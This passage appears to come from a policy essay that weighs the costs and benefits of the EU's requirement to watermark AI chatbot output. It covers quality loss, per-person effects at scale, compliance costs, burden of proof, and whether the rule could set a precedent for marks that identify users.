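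A study showing that a watermark reduces a chatbot's value by less than 0.1% only sets an upper limit on the loss. The actual effect could be a smaller loss, no loss, or a small gain. A critic who treats the upper limit as the likely loss makes the same kind of mistake as a company that treats "not significant" as zero. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about change in general, that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

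### One cent each

Small effects can matter when they reach many people. A loss worth one cent a year to each of the EU's 450 million residents comes to €4.5 million a year. No test of user ratings could detect a loss of one cent per person, which is 0.004% of the yearly price of a chatbot that costs €20 a month.

Benefits should be treated the same way. In the earlier invented fraud example, people checked one message in a hundred and the benefit was €5 million a year, which would just outweigh a loss of one cent per person. Anyone who dismisses that loss as too small to notice should be ready to dismiss a gain of the same size spread equally thinly.

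Some costs fall heavily on a small number of people. If a false accusation harms a student by the equivalent of €10,000, then 450 such accusations a year also cost €4.5 million. Many people would consider this worse than 450 million losses of one cent, and for the same reason would give extra weight to stopping a fraud that takes someone's savings. But anyone who gives concentrated harms extra weight has to do so both for the harms the rules cause and for those they prevent, and nobody has good figures for either.

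Critics of the watermark have focused mostly on the loss of quality, which may be one of its smaller costs. By mid-November, 103 organisations had signed the provider section of the Code. If each spent €500,000 a year on marks, detectors and paperwork, the total would be €51.5 million, or about 11 cents for each EU resident. The €500,000 is a guess, and the real average could be much higher or lower. On this guess, though, compliance would cost about eleven times as much as a one-cent loss of quality, and the rule would need benefits of more than 11 cents a person to be worth having.

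With stakes this low on both sides, neither supporters nor opponents of the rules should face a very heavy burden of proof. Strong evidence is worth demanding when a mistake would be expensive or permanent. If a mistake would cost a few cents per person, a cheap trial with a fixed review date is often better than a long argument about who bears the burden.

### Would a harmless rule lead to harmful ones?

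A rule that does no harm could still be a mistake if it makes harmful rules more likely. This precedent argument is probably the best reason to oppose a watermark that one believes to be harmless, and it can hold even if the harmful rules are unlikely. Suppose some future rule would cost €1 billion a year, and accepting the watermark raises its probability from 10% to 10.5%. That increase adds an expected cost of €5 million a year, as much as the hypothetical benefit from less fraud.

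However, the argument depends on the extra half a percentage point, not on the 10%. Evidence that the EU may pass bad laws, or has passed some, doesn't show that this law makes another one more likely. The EU required a common charger before it required a watermark, but that doesn't show that the first rule led to the second. Lawmakers would presumably have added the watermark requirement without the charger rule, and both may reflect a parliament that likes regulating technology.

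One rule could lead to another in a few ways. The most convincing is that once every large provider has software that hides a signal in text, it becomes easier for a government to ask for a different signal, such as one that identifies the user. Lawmakers may also learn that companies comply with little resistance, sometimes worldwide. And people may come to accept invisible changes to their text.

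A mild rule could also make a harsher one less likely. If it works, it may satisfy voters who would otherwise support the harsher rule. It can also make politicians more cautious if it annoys people. Frustration with cookie banners, for example, has helped to produce proposals for relaxing the law. If the watermarking rule lowered the probability of the €1 billion rule by half a percentage point, the same calculation would give a benefit of €5 million a year.

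Casper and colleagues reply to the fear of a slippery slope. They agree that "regulatory and liability creep are real phenomena", but argue that process rules lead to stricter ones only if the information they produce persuades policymakers. They think it would be strange to try to protect a democracy from information about what it consumes. This is a good reply to a company that fears what a risk assessment might reveal, but it does little to reassure someone who fears that a government will use the same equipment for surveillance, since that government may not care what the evidence shows.

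There is little evidence so far on whether mild technology rules lead to stricter ones. The EU doesn't seem to move only toward stricter rules, since in July it gave older systems four extra months to comply with the marking duty. Researchers could test the precedent argument by comparing areas where the EU narrowly adopted a mild technology rule with similar areas where it narrowly failed to, and checking whether stricter rules followed more often in the first group. That would be difficult because close comparisons are rare.

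For watermarks, easily recognised warning signs would include an official proposal that cites Article 50 as a reason to control what AI systems may write, a revision of the Code to include marks that identify individual users, or a court order to use existing marks for that purpose. The Code's planned reduction of the 200-token threshold would be a weak sign, because the drafters announced it from the start and it wouldn't change what the mark reveals. People who have no objection to today's watermark could consistently oppose a request to identify users.
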